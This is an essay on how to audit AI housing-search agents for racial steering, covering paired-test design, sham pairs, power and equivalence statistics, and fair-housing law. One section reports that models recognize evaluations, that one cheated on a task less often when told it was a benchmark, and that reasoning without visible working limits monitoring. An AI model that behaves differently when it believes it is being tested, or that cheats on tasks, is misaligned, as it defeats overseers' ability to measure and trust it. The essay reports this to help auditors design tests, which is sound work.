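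5. Randomize the order. A coin toss decides which nurse asks first, and the second asks within minutes, since homes sell and websites change. If the auditor supplies the listings, both nurses should get them in the same order. Lo shuffled the list once for each renter and then kept that order for every version of the request, so a home's place on the list couldn't explain a difference between them.

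6. Run replicates and sham pairs. Language models have a setting for how much their answers vary, and Lo left it at the default because ordinary users get the default. The auditor should do the same and send each request several times. A sham pair then compares two runs by the same nurse as if they came from different people. If the White share of the recommended areas differs by nine points in a typical sham pair and ten in a typical real one, the choir line is doing very little.

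7. Log everything. The record should include the model version, the time, the full text in both directions, every search the agent ran, every listing that came back and every listing it showed. The auditor should also file the plan with a public registry before starting. Lo wrote the analysis plan in advance but never registered it, so readers have to rely on the dates of Lo's own files.

Seeding adds randomness that a pasted profile doesn't have. The assistant's replies vary, so two accounts that receive identical messages can end up with different notes. For example, one nurse's profile might include a preference for short answers while the other's doesn't. With only one account per nurse, the auditor would mistake this chance difference for an effect of the choir. It is safer to seed many accounts for each nurse, perhaps ten or more, and to build sham pairs from different accounts.

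Past conversations from real people are also hard to match because people talk about different things. Tonneau and colleagues took conversations from two collections and grouped them into sets with one from each demographic group. In one collection, different users had opened their conversations with the same message, so the researchers could hold the topic roughly constant. Scripted sessions give tighter control but sound less like any particular person, so an audit could reasonably use both.

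### The identity effect

The auditor next needs a definition of the quantity to estimate. Let Y(s,r,v) be an outcome, such as the White share of the areas the agent recommends. Here s is the scenario, r is the identity (1 for the AME nurse, 0 for the Lutheran nurse) and v is a value or wish that both nurses have stated in the same words. Each Y is an average over replicates. The identity effect for a given wish is then

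D(v) = average over all scenarios of [Y(s,1,v) − Y(s,0,v)]

The table gives invented results for four versions of the request.

| What both nurses say they want | AME nurse: White share | Lutheran nurse: White share | Identity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the basics | 58% | 62% | −4 points |
| At most 30 minutes from work | 60% | 61% | −1 point |
| To live near the county hospital, in Eastfield | 35% | 35% | 0 |
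| "A strong sense of community" | 41% | 66% | −25 points |

The hospital lowers the White share a great deal, but equally for both nurses, so the agent is following a wish. The request for community produces different results for the two nurses. The last identity effect minus the first is −25 − (−4) = −21 points, which is how much more the choir line matters once the agent has to interpret the word "community". If the effect were −4 in every row, the agent would have a small constant lean that didn't depend on what the nurses asked for. An audit that used only the basic request would have found the 4-point effect but missed the additional 21 points.

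This comparison works only if every scenario appears with every wish. In Lo's main experiment, each renter had a single priority, so comparing priorities meant comparing renters with different budgets and workplaces. Lo first interpreted the results as showing that models ignore what renters say matters most. When Lo then changed only the sentence about priorities and kept the same renter and listings, the recommendations moved clearly in the requested direction, and Lo withdrew the earlier claim.

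When a wish comes from earlier sessions, the product stores its own version of it. Both nurses might say that they like knowing their neighbors, but one profile might record "values friendly neighbors" and the other "values her church community". The nurses' profiles would then differ before either had asked for a home. The auditor should therefore treat the stored notes as an outcome too, and compare them between the nurses before looking at any listings.

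D(v) can also miss differences between the two nurses' recommendations. It can be zero if the agent sends the AME nurse to whiter areas in half the scenarios and less white areas in the other half. And two areas with the same White share can differ in schools, pollution or distance from a motorway. A useful second measure is overlap, the share of recommended areas that the two nurses have in common. If two runs by the same nurse share four areas out of five, but runs by different nurses share only two, the choir line is changing the answers, even if the White share stays the same. Overlap won't show whether the change harms anyone, but the auditor can use it to decide which results to examine more closely.

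### Separating the explanations

The audits by Lo and by Samad and colleagues differed in task, cue and models, so nobody can say which of these explains their different results. A new audit should test each task (open recommendation and a fixed list) with each cue (a stated race, a name and past sessions), using the same models and cities throughout. Including an older model such as GPT-4o, if OpenAI still offers it, would show whether the models have changed.

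| Where the gap between the nurses appears | What it points to |
|---|---|
| With every cue in open recommendation, but never on a fixed list | The freedom to choose areas |
| In both tasks, but only when the user states her race | The strength of the cue |
| Only when a stated race and open recommendation occur together | A combination that neither earlier study could isolate |
| In both tasks and with every cue, but only in older models | Changes in the models |

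An auditor with a limited budget should use one good list of names and spend the rest on testing past conversations and stated labels, because more names would add little. Tonneau and colleagues drew names from three sources that hardly overlapped, and the resulting shifts in the models' answers correlated at about 0.99 across sources. The correlation was lower between names and stated labels (0.84) and between past conversations and the other cues (about 0.7).

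The fixed list needs a different design from Lo's. Lo designed two thirds of the listings to fail one of the renter's requirements, so that mistakes could be counted. To detect steering, it would be better to pair every home in Eastfield with one in Northgate that has the same price, size and commute. An agent that ranks on those facts alone has no reason to prefer either suburb, so a consistent difference between the homes recommended to the nurses would have to come from something else in the context.

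The number of listings the agent chooses from also has to stay constant. When Lo asked a model for the cheapest suitable homes, its answer included the very cheapest 93.7% of the time with ten listings, but only 53.5% of the time with eighty. If an agent's search returns twenty homes for one nurse and eighty for the other, the second nurse will probably get worse picks even if the ranking doesn't depend on who she is.

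An auditor who builds a simple agent and controls its search tool can also swap the lists of homes. The AME nurse's search produces one list and the Lutheran nurse's search produces another. The model then ranks each list twice, once with each nurse's profile in its context. The figures here are invented and show the White share of residents around the homes the agent shows the user.

| | Ranked with the AME nurse's profile | Ranked with the Lutheran nurse's profile |
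|---|---|---|
| List from the AME nurse's search | 42% | 44% |
| List from the Lutheran nurse's search | 63% | 65% |

Without any swapping, the nurses would see 42% and 65%, a gap of 23 points. Changing only the list moves the figure by 21 points, and changing only the profile moves it by 2. Nearly all of the steering in this example happens in the search, so retraining the ranking step would barely reduce it.

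A crossed design is inexpensive with direct access to a model. A design with 20 scenarios in each of four cities, three wishes, two identities, three cues, two tasks and five replicates requires 14,400 requests. Lo paid about a tenth of a cent per request for the cheapest model and 4.5 cents for the most expensive, so the full design would cost roughly $15 to $650 per model. An agent that runs several searches per request would cost more, but money is still unlikely to be the obstacle.

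### What to record at each stage

Steering can enter when the agent searches, retrieves, ranks or describes, so each stage needs its own outcomes.

| Stage | Outcome | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Areas | White share, poverty and school scores of the areas searched, and the overlap between the two users |
| Retrieval | Listings omitted | Suitable homes on the market that day that never reached the user |
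| Ranking | Price | Cost of the recommended homes, compared with the cheapest suitable ones available |
| Description | School and crime information | Facts the agent gave about the same home or area, and whether the user had asked for them |
| Description | Tone | Encouragement, warnings and remarks about who would fit in |
| Any stage | Refusals | Answers that decline, or that offer a fair housing notice in place of homes |

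Omissions are the hardest of these to measure, because the auditor needs to know what was available. Lo collected 4,257 active listings in New York and removed those with missing or extreme values or no subway within walking distance. The remaining 3,885 were the listings each renter could have had. An auditor of a product could gather listings from the same site on the same day. Any such list will lack some facts, such as whether a building takes dogs. An auditor should follow Lo's rule of marking these as unknown and never guessing, since a guess could differ between suburbs.

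Comparing prices can show worse service even when the agent recommends similar areas. If the agent shows both nurses homes in Northgate, but hers cost $20,000 more than similar homes on the same street, an audit that compares only neighborhoods would miss the difference.

The last three outcomes need human readers as well as software. Lo dropped a plan to have people read the answers after a keyword search found no refusals. That was sensible for refusals, because every answer Lo analyzed contained real listings, but a keyword search can't find a library that the agent failed to mention. To find such omissions, a reader has to compare both nurses' descriptions of the same house, with names and churches removed, and list the facts that appear in only one. Two readers should do this separately, without knowing which nurse received which description. Using a language model as the reader would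 be cheaper, but Lo warns that it may share the assumptions of the model it is judging.

### Testing the model or the product

An auditor can send prompts to a model through the interface that developers use, or can open an account and use the product as a customer would. Lo tested the model directly. A named version stays the same for as long as its developer offers it, so other researchers can repeat the test, and the auditor controls everything in the context. Lo describes a product as a series of steps run on an inventory that changes daily. If the product doesn't show a cheap apartment, an outsider can't tell whether the search never found it or the ranking left it out.

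Lo understates how well product tests can identify causes, concluding that they have high realism but almost no power to do so. If the auditor assigns the choir line to accounts at random and the nurses still get different homes, then the choir line caused the difference somewhere in the product. The auditor can't tell which component was responsible, but knowing that wouldn't help a nurse who never hears about Northgate. HUD's testers couldn't see how a broker had arrived at a list of addresses either, and their results were still informative.

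Direct tests leave out parts of the product that may matter. Samad and colleagues switched off internet access to study the underlying models, so their results don't cover what happens when an agent reads live listings or when a property site applies a fair housing filter to the answer. A product could steer less than its model because of such a filter, or more because it has the user's location and a year of conversations.

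The two kinds of test complement each other. A small set of pairs run on the product shows whether home seekers face a problem now, and the crossed design run on the model helps explain it. Lo's unused plan for a product trial called for 20 renters to ask three products on a single day, by hand or with an automated browser, and for a check that the recommended homes existed and were still on the market. Twenty renters would be too few for a steering audit, but the check is worth including because unavailable listings are useless to home seekers and one nurse might get more of them than the other.

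Because products change without notice, an auditor should run both members of a pair at the same time and repeat the audit every few months. Companies also test new versions on only some accounts. Random assignment keeps these tests from favoring either nurse on average, and sham pairs drawn from different accounts will include the extra variation.

### Several cities

A result from one city is weak evidence about another. Samad and colleagues found that results varied widely between Los Angeles, New York and Houston, and they conclude that "the city is not a neutral testing unit". In their view, differences between cities are part of what an audit measures, so an auditor shouldn't treat additional cities as an optional check at the end.

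An audit should estimate the identity effect separately for each city before combining the results, because an effect of −10 points in Chicago and +10 in Houston would average to zero. The range of scores also differs by city. On the opportunity index that Samad and colleagues used, zip codes ranged from −17.4 to 9.97 in Los Angeles and from −11.6 to 8.55 in Chicago. A five-point gap between two buyers therefore covers about a quarter of the range in Chicago but less than a fifth in Los Angeles.

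Audits so far have concentrated on very large cities. Someone buying in Little Rock can't learn much from them, particularly because a model's training data probably contains far less about that city's neighborhoods. A better selection would include a segregated city and a less segregated one, some fast-growing cities, and at least one of modest size.

### Models that recognize a test

Newer models often notice when someone is testing them, and they may behave differently as a result. In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026),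 a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. That test wasn't about housing, and a request for a two-bedroom home is a much more ordinary prompt.

In a fair housing audit, an agent's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the agent's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same whether or not the model recognizes one. cheema criticizes Anthropic for being unclear about how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test, and for giving little or no estimate of how much that awareness changes what the model does.

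The evidence is mixed on whether agents behave better when they think they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in comparable real use. The models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were on their best behavior. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially and in opposite directions.

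An informal experiment points to a larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings, which come from a single artificial task, very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

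If models react more to what a test is for than to being tested at all, auditors should worry most about prompts that reveal an interest in fair housing, such as "I am a Black homebuyer" followed by a request for five zip codes. If a model recognized the test equally often for both members of a pair, the effect would largely cancel out. But it may be more alert to discrimination when the buyer is Black than when she is white, and be careful only with the Black buyer. A choir rehearsal mentioned two weeks earlier, among remarks about a dog, reveals much less about the test's purpose. Seeding profiles through past sessions therefore makes the test harder to recognize as well as more realistic.

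The auditor can also measure directly whether the agent behaves differently when told it is being tested, by adding a sentence that announces a fair housing test to half the pairs, chosen at random. If the identity effect is 12 points without the sentence and 2 with it, the agent behaves better when told about the test. The 12-point figure may then be too low, because the agent may have detected some of the unannounced tests. If the sentence makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent might behave the same whether or not it is tested, or it might have already recognized every request as a test.

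An auditor can't tell whether an agent is steering users just by reading its written reasoning. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do that does not need to write "she sings in an AME choir, so Eastfield" before it picks a suburb. A mention of the choir would be useful evidence, but if there is none, the auditor still has to compare the homes.

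### Why matched users are not enough

An agent that passes the paired test perfectly may still give its real users very different results, because their profiles differ.

In an invented example, 60% of the users in group A have a stored wish to live near the county hospital, and 20% of those in group B do. The agent recommends areas that are 70% White on average to users without the wish and 40% White to users with it, whichever group they belong to. The wish therefore lowers the White share by 30 points. A matched test compares an A user and a B user who both have the wish, or who both lack it, and finds a difference of 0. But the averages for the two groups are:

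- Group A: (0.6 × 40) + (0.4 × 70) = 52%
- Group B: (0.2 × 40) + (0.8 × 70) = 64%

The groups' results differ by 12 points, which is (0.6 − 0.2) × 30. To find this difference, an auditor has to run a population audit, which examines real users or invented users whose profiles vary as real users' profiles do.

In general the gap between two groups has two parts. Let p_A(v) and p_B(v) be the shares of each group with wish v, and let Y(A,v) and Y(B,v) be their average results. Then

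gap = sum over v of p_A(v) × [Y(A,v) − Y(B,v)] + sum over v of [p_A(v) − p_B(v)] × Y(B,v)

The first sum is the difference in treatment between users with the same wish, weighted by how common each wish is in group A. It is zero in the example. The second sum is the difference that comes from the groups having different wishes, here (0.4 × 40) − (0.4 × 70), or −12 points. The two sums can also have opposite signs and cancel. An agent that steered group A toward less White areas could show no overall gap if group A's wishes shifted its results toward Whiter areas by the same amount, so a population audit can't replace the paired test either.

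Whether the 12 points are a fault depends largely on how the wish got into the profiles. If the users in group A work at the hospital and asked to live nearby, the agent has given them what they wanted. If they mentioned the hospital once, two years ago, when a parent was ill, the agent is relying on a wish they may never have had. And if the product inferred the wish from some trait more common in group A, it made the same kind of guess a steering broker makes, before the search began. A paired test can detect that guess if it builds the profiles through earlier sessions, but not if it pastes identical wishes into both profiles, because that skips the step where the guess is made. A population audit should therefore record, for each stored wish, whether the user stated it, when, and whether she agrees with it now.

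Of the existing housing audits, only the one by Samad and colleagues comes close to this idea. Citing a review of the online lender Upstart, they note that an auditor can test both for the direct use of race or its proxies and for a system's broader effects on each group. Their own study tests only for direct use.

The company that runs the agent could do a population audit most easily because it has the profiles, requests and results. But it usually doesn't know its users' race, so it would have to ask them or, as Meta did, estimate it from names and postal codes, which introduces errors.

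Outsiders could recruit volunteers instead. Each volunteer would tell the auditors her race, send the same request from her own account, and share the answer. She would then repeat the request with memory switched off. If the gap between racial groups is 12 points with memory and 3 without, most of it comes from the stored profiles, and the rest may come from things like location. Because the accounts and their histories would be real, the model would be less likely to detect a test. But using the same request would miss any differences in what people ask for, and volunteers may differ from other users.

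## How large must a difference be before it counts?

A difference between the answers two users receive is evidence of steering only if it is larger than chance would produce between two sets of answers to the same user. The auditor should also decide, before seeing the results, how large a difference must be to matter. A hypothetical audit shows how to do both.

In each of 200 scenarios, a White-cued user and a Black-cued user make the same request five times each. The auditor averages the White share of the recommended areas over each user's five requests, then subtracts the Black-cued user's average from the White-cued user's. On average, the White-cued user's areas are 3.0 percentage points higher in White share. The standard deviation of the 200 differences, a measure of their spread, is 12 points.

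### Is the average more than chance?

The standard error measures how much the 3.0 would typically move if the auditor repeated the audit with 200 new scenarios:

standard error = 12 / √200 = 0.85 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, from about 1.3 to 4.7 points. The t statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is 3.0 / 0.85, or about 3.5. If the cue had no effect, an average at least that far from zero would occur in about one audit in 2,000.

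The interval estimates the average difference, so it is a poor guide to the difference in any one scenario. With a standard deviation of 12 points, most individual differences would fall between −21 and 27 points.

Comparing the two users within each scenario makes an effect much easier to detect when scenarios vary widely. Suppose the White share varies by 20 points from scenario to scenario because some cities are whiter than others. An auditor who compared the two users' overall averages as if they came from unrelated samples would get a standard error of 2.0 and an interval from −0.9 to 6.9, and would miss the effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation for comparing two language models on the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two users of one model.

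A randomization test reaches the same answer without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve. If the cue makes no difference, swapping the two users' labels in any scenario changes only the sign of that scenario's difference. A computer therefore gives each of the 200 differences a 50% chance of having its sign flipped, recalculates the average, and repeats this 10,000 times. In the invented audit, only about six of those averages would be 3.0 points or more from zero. Lo used this test because some outcomes, such as the share of broken requirements, were mostly zeros, and the usual formulas can be unreliable for such data.

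These calculations can't correct for badly matched pairs. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models judge job applications, loan files and emergency patients under different names. In one side experiment, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, with an interval well away from zero. The gap vanished once they accounted for an error in their schedule, which had assigned Black names to weaker applications.

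### What sham pairs add

The auditor can also count pairs, as HUD did with human testers. Here, a pair counts for one side if the areas' White shares differ by more than 3 percentage points. Each sham pair compares five runs by one user with five more runs by the same user.

| | First user's areas whiter | Second user's areas whiter | Within 3 points | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs (White-cued user first) | 100 | 62 | 38 | 50% | 19 points |
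| Sham pairs | 78 | 79 | 43 | 39% | −0.5 points |

Chance alone produces a gross difference (the share of pairs that favored one side) of about 39%, so a result of 50% is less alarming than it sounds. Turner and colleagues point out that testing the gross difference against zero is meaningless, because a single pair that favors the white tester proves that it isn't zero. The sham rate is a better baseline.

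The net difference (that share minus the other side's) is 19 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 31. A shift of 3 points in every scenario, on top of ordinary noise, would produce the same counts, so this result does not mean that the agent steered 19% of Black users. The net difference also depends on the 3-point cutoff. With a 10-point cutoff, the counts would be roughly 56 and 28, and the net difference would be 14 points. An auditor should therefore choose the cutoff in advance and report the average alongside the counts.

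The agent favored the White-cued user in 50% of real pairs, compared with 39% by chance in the sham pairs, and the Black-cued user in 31%, compared with 39.5%. This pattern is consistent with a general tendency to favor White-cued users. If the agent steered in opposite directions in different cities, both percentages could exceed the sham rates while the average difference stayed near zero. An auditor who ignored direction and counted only whether the areas differed would find differences in 81% of real pairs and 78.5% of sham pairs, and might wrongly conclude that the cue hardly mattered.

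Sham pairs have to average the same number of runs as the real pairs. If the auditor used single runs for the sham pairs but averages of five for the real ones, the sham differences would be much noisier, and the auditor could mistake real steering for chance.

The closest human equivalent is the "triad" test, which adds a second tester of the same race. Turner and colleagues ran 70 in Baltimore and 70 in Miami. Same-race testers were generally treated differently about as often as the minority tester was favored over the white tester. This supports subtracting the rate at which minority testers were favored from the rate at which white testers were favored, to remove differences due to chance. But there were exceptions, such as rental applications. The landlord asked only the Black tester to fill one out in 29.6% of the Black and white pairs, while two testers of the same race differed on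 this in only 9.9% of tests. Some of the Black testers' advantage was therefore probably systematic, and subtraction would have removed it as if it were chance. The samples were small, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, applied a noise baseline to Google and Bing. Identical searches can return different results because the index changes, data centers are inconsistent and the companies run experiments. The researchers created accounts that differed in one feature at a time, such as profile details or search history. Only login status and location changed the results by more than the baseline.

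The same approach works for the overlap between two users' recommended areas. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers, compared the overlap between two ways of reaching a model with the average overlap between repeat runs using the same one.

### How many scenarios are enough?

Power is the probability that an audit will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Auditors commonly aim for 80%. Miller gives a formula that, for this audit, becomes

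scenarios = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² / (difference to detect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The auditor needs about 283 scenarios to detect a difference of 2 points. With only 200, the chance of detecting it would be about 65%. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 1,130 scenarios, four times as many as detecting 2.

Running each scenario more often, instead of writing new ones, reduces only the noise between runs. In this example, the standard deviation of 12 points gives a total variance of 144 (12 squared). The sham differences have a standard deviation of 11, so noise between runs accounts for 121 of that variance. The other 23 comes from the cue mattering more in some scenarios than in others. The table shows how this affects an audit's ability to detect a difference of 2 points.

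| Replicates per user | Standard deviation of differences | Scenarios needed | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 1,233 | 2,466 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 283 | 2,830 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 164 | 3,280 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 105 | 4,200 |
| Unlimited | 4.8 | 46 | – |

Replicates let the auditor use fewer scenarios but require more requests overall, and no number of replicates makes up for having fewer than 46 scenarios. A single run per user needs the fewest requests, but the auditor can't measure the noise. Five runs per user is a reasonable compromise when scenarios take effort to write and requests are easy to make.

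A worse mistake is to treat every answer as an independent observation. In the invented audit, pooling all 1,000 pairs of answers would do little harm, giving a standard error of 0.79 instead of 0.85. But if the 1,000 pairs came from ten scenarios with 100 replicates each, pooling would still give 0.79, while the correct figure would be 1.70. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, refers to this error by its statistical name, pseudoreplication. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of advice on quitting smoking, avoided it by averaging five repetitions of each question before comparing personas.

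Scenarios can be related too. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Scenarios set in the same city should be grouped in the same way, because one quirk in how the agent treats Houston could affect every scenario set there. An auditor who runs 200 scenarios in four cities can describe the agent's behavior in those cities fairly well, but can't say much about its behavior in other cities.

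The auditor also should not remove the noise by setting the model's temperature (the setting that controls how much its answers vary) to zero. At zero, the agent would give each user whichever answer it had picked most often for her. If it had picked Eastfield in 49% of runs for one user and 51% for the other, a 2-point gap would become a 100-point one. If the figures were 60% and 90%, both users would always get Eastfield and a real gap would disappear. Miller advises against the adjustment for this kind of reason. Vohra and Ravikiran used a temperature of zero and acknowledge that their intervals leave out variation between runs.

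Before trusting a null result, an auditor can check that the analysis can detect an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in their patient rankings. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. A housing auditor could run the same check by adding 2 points to one side of every sham pair.

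### Many comparisons

An audit usually makes several comparisons. For example, testing four outcomes in each of three cities takes 12. If the agent treats everyone alike and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 12 comparisons, a result needs a p-value below 0.0042. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the cue had no effect.) The 3-point difference meets this threshold, with a p-value of about 0.0005. However, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power now takes about 495 scenarios instead of 283.

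The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which both Lo and Vohra and Ravikiran used, is less strict than Bonferroni. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/12, the second with 0.05 × 2/12 and so on. Suppose the smallest four are 0.0005, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03. Bonferroni accepts only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first three, because the third is below its limit of 0.0125. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%, which suits an auditor looking for leads, while Bonferroni suits one about to accuse a company.

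Correcting for multiple comparisons can also hide a real effect when many of the comparisons are of little interest. Lo's strongest neighborhood result was that Claude chose less white areas for voucher holders. Its p-value of 0.0015 would be persuasive on its own, but correcting for 105 comparisons raised it to 0.158. Lo recommends a new study that tests only the effect of the voucher. Naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory would have avoided much of the problem.

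### When can an auditor say that treatment is equal?

A result that isn't statistically significant does not show equal treatment. A small audit will find nothing significant unless the agent treats users very differently. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give an example from one of their own studies. Two ways of training a model scored within 0.006 of each other, and the study tried to show they were equal to within 0.01. With two training runs of each method, it had about a 3% chance of succeeding. Even if the methods were exactly equal, it would have needed 12 runs of each for an 80% chance.

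An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large, and the data have to show otherwise. In practice, the agent passes if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%.)

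In the invented audit, the 90% interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points. With a margin of 2 points, the agent fails because the interval extends above the margin. But the auditor can't claim that the true difference exceeds 2 points, since the interval also includes values as low as 1.6. The table compares this result with three other invented ones.

| Scenarios | Average difference | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
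|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 | Yes | No |
| 200 | 1.0 | −0.4 to 2.4 | No | No |
| 200 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes |

The second result is inconclusive, and an ordinary significance test would not flag the agent. The last result shows a real difference that is smaller than the margin. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests because ordinary tests miss real disparities in small datasets and flag trivial ones in large datasets. It also argues that a company should have to show that it is within tolerance. That seems right for a company that wants to advertise its agent as fair, but the audit has to be large enough that a fair agent has a good chance of passing. With 200 scenarios, an agent that treated both users identically would pass only about half the time. The audit would need about 309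 scenarios to give that agent an 80% chance of passing.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the effects reported in an earlier study. They could rule out an effect that large for ratings of job applicants and, only after collecting more data, for hiring rankings. They could not rule it out for rankings in lending or emergency care, so they treat those cases as open even though they found no significant effects in either.

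Choosing the margin is the hardest part, and statistics can't do it. Two points may sound strict, but the average gap between white and Black buyers in HUD's 2012 study was smaller than that. A large enough audit with a 2-point margin might have cleared those brokers, even though many individual pairs saw very different areas. A margin on the average should come with a second one for overlap or for the gross difference above the sham rate. (How a court would treat any of these numbers is a separate matter.)

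Lo used an equivalence test, with a margin of $50 a month, only to check whether a more precise instruction helped the model find cheaper homes. Lo didn't apply the test to the identity cues, and warned that the study could have missed a $50 effect on rent. The null result on rent is probably stronger than that warning suggests. Black-sounding names changed the rent gap by $7.82 a month (p = 0.53), which implies a standard error of about $12.50 and a 90% interval from about −$13 to $28, well within the $50 margin. Lo gives $350 as a detectable effect, but that figure seems to describe the spread of individual scenarios, which is much wider than the uncertainty of their average. The $50 margin was meant for another comparison, though, and this calculation covers only rent.

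### Should noise between runs veto a finding?

Lo also decided in advance not to count an effect as systematic bias, whatever its p-value, if the variance between replicates exceeds the variance due to the identity cue. The rule is meant to keep auditors from mistaking run-to-run variation for a disparity, an error Lo thinks earlier audits have not consistently guarded against.

The worry is sound, but the rule wrongly compares the variance between group averages with the variance of a single answer. In the invented audit, a single answer has a standard deviation of about 17 points between runs, a variance of roughly 300. Two groups whose averages are 3 points apart have a variance of 3²/2, or 4.5. The rule would therefore discard this finding, along with any gap smaller than about 25 points. Adding scenarios wouldn't help, because the noise in a single answer stays the same however many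 answers the auditor collects. More answers do reduce the uncertainty of the average, which the standard error already measures.

A small average shift can affect many people. Suppose the recommended areas average 60% White for White-cued users and 57% for Black-cued users, with a standard deviation of 17 points in each group. About 12% of White-cued users and 16% of Black-cued users would then be recommended areas less than 40% White. That is nearly 4,000 extra people for every 100,000 Black-cued users, and none of them could tell from their own results that the recommendations had shifted.

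In Lo's own study, the rule excluded Claude's $27.60-a-month effect for voucher holders because repeat runs varied by about $80. The effect had a p-value of 0.0007 before correction and 0.0021 after it. It helped renters, but the rule applies regardless of direction, so it would also have excluded an equally well-supported penalty of $331 a year on every voucher holder.

Comparing an effect with the noise is still useful for describing the effect, because it indicates whether one user could notice the difference or whether it appears only across many users. Sham pairs and a correct standard error protect against false alarms without hiding small effects.

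### Missing answers

Some answers can't be analyzed because the model refuses, breaks off or replies in the wrong format. This can bias a comparison if one group has more unusable answers than another. In Lo's tests of GPT-5.6 Luna, 4.74% of answers were unusable when the renter gave no name, compared with 2.37% when the name was Black-sounding. Differences this large across all four versions of the request would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

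Worst-case bounds show how much the gap could matter. The auditor fills in every missing answer with the value that would make the difference as large as possible, then with the value that would make it as small as possible. Suppose the invented audit had lost 4.74% of the White-cued user's answers and 2.37% of the Black-cued user's, and the observed averages were 60% and 57%. A White share can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the extremes are:

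- Smallest difference: (0.9526 × 60 + 0.0474 × 0) − (0.9763 × 57 + 0.0237 × 100) = −0.9 points
- Largest difference: (0.9526 × 60 + 0.0474 × 100) − (0.9763 × 57 + 0.0237 × 0) = 6.2 points

The 3-point finding no longer looks secure, even before allowing for sampling error. These extremes are far-fetched, since every missing answer would have to name areas with no White residents, or areas with only White residents. An auditor could set narrower limits in advance, based on the areas that exist in each city. But even a few missing answers can obscure a small effect. When Claude 3 Opus gave usable answers for only 74% of Black mortgage applicants, the missing answers alone left their approval rate uncertain by 26 points.

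Lo's bounds for Black-sounding names run from −$120 to $140 a month on rent, around an observed difference of about $5. Lo finds it reassuring that they include zero. Checking whether the bounds include zero is the right test of a positive finding, which has to survive the worst case. For a null result, including zero offers little reassurance, because the missing answers could still hide a difference of $140, though that is unlikely with so few missing. Lo proposes having the provider enforce the answer format so that almost no answers go missing, which is better than any calculation.

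## What would an audit result prove in law, and who could act on it?

A well-run paired audit can prove that a cue about race changed the homes a housing agent recommended. No court appears to have decided whether that alone makes the company behind the agent liable for steering. A fair housing group that runs the audit may lack standing to sue over the result, because the Supreme Court tightened the standing rules for organizations in 2024.

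### Can software act "because of" race?

Suppose an audit shows that adding the line about the AME choir, and changing nothing else, moves a nurse's recommendations from Northgate to Eastfield.

On one view, that is enough for disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the Supreme Court asked whether changing the employee's sex would have changed the employer's decision, and a paired audit measures almost the same thing. Posner's remark that steering implies "different treatment of testers" of different races also fits this view. The audit is better evidence of cause than a test of human brokers, because two human testers never match perfectly.

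The opposing view is that discrimination requires a person or company that intends it. HUD argues in its April letter that acting because of race involves "an intentional choice". When a broker treats two clients differently, a court can infer that race motivated him. With a housing agent, perhaps nobody at the company knew the choir line existed, and the company may have told the model not to discriminate. *Bostock* doesn't settle this, because it concerned decisions people made.

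A plaintiff could reply that the company did make a choice when it let the model use stored profiles to search for homes. Otherwise, a brokerage could escape liability by replacing brokers with a program that makes the same guesses about clients. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible, but it stretches the meaning of "intentional", and a judge who takes HUD's definition literally would probably reject the argument.

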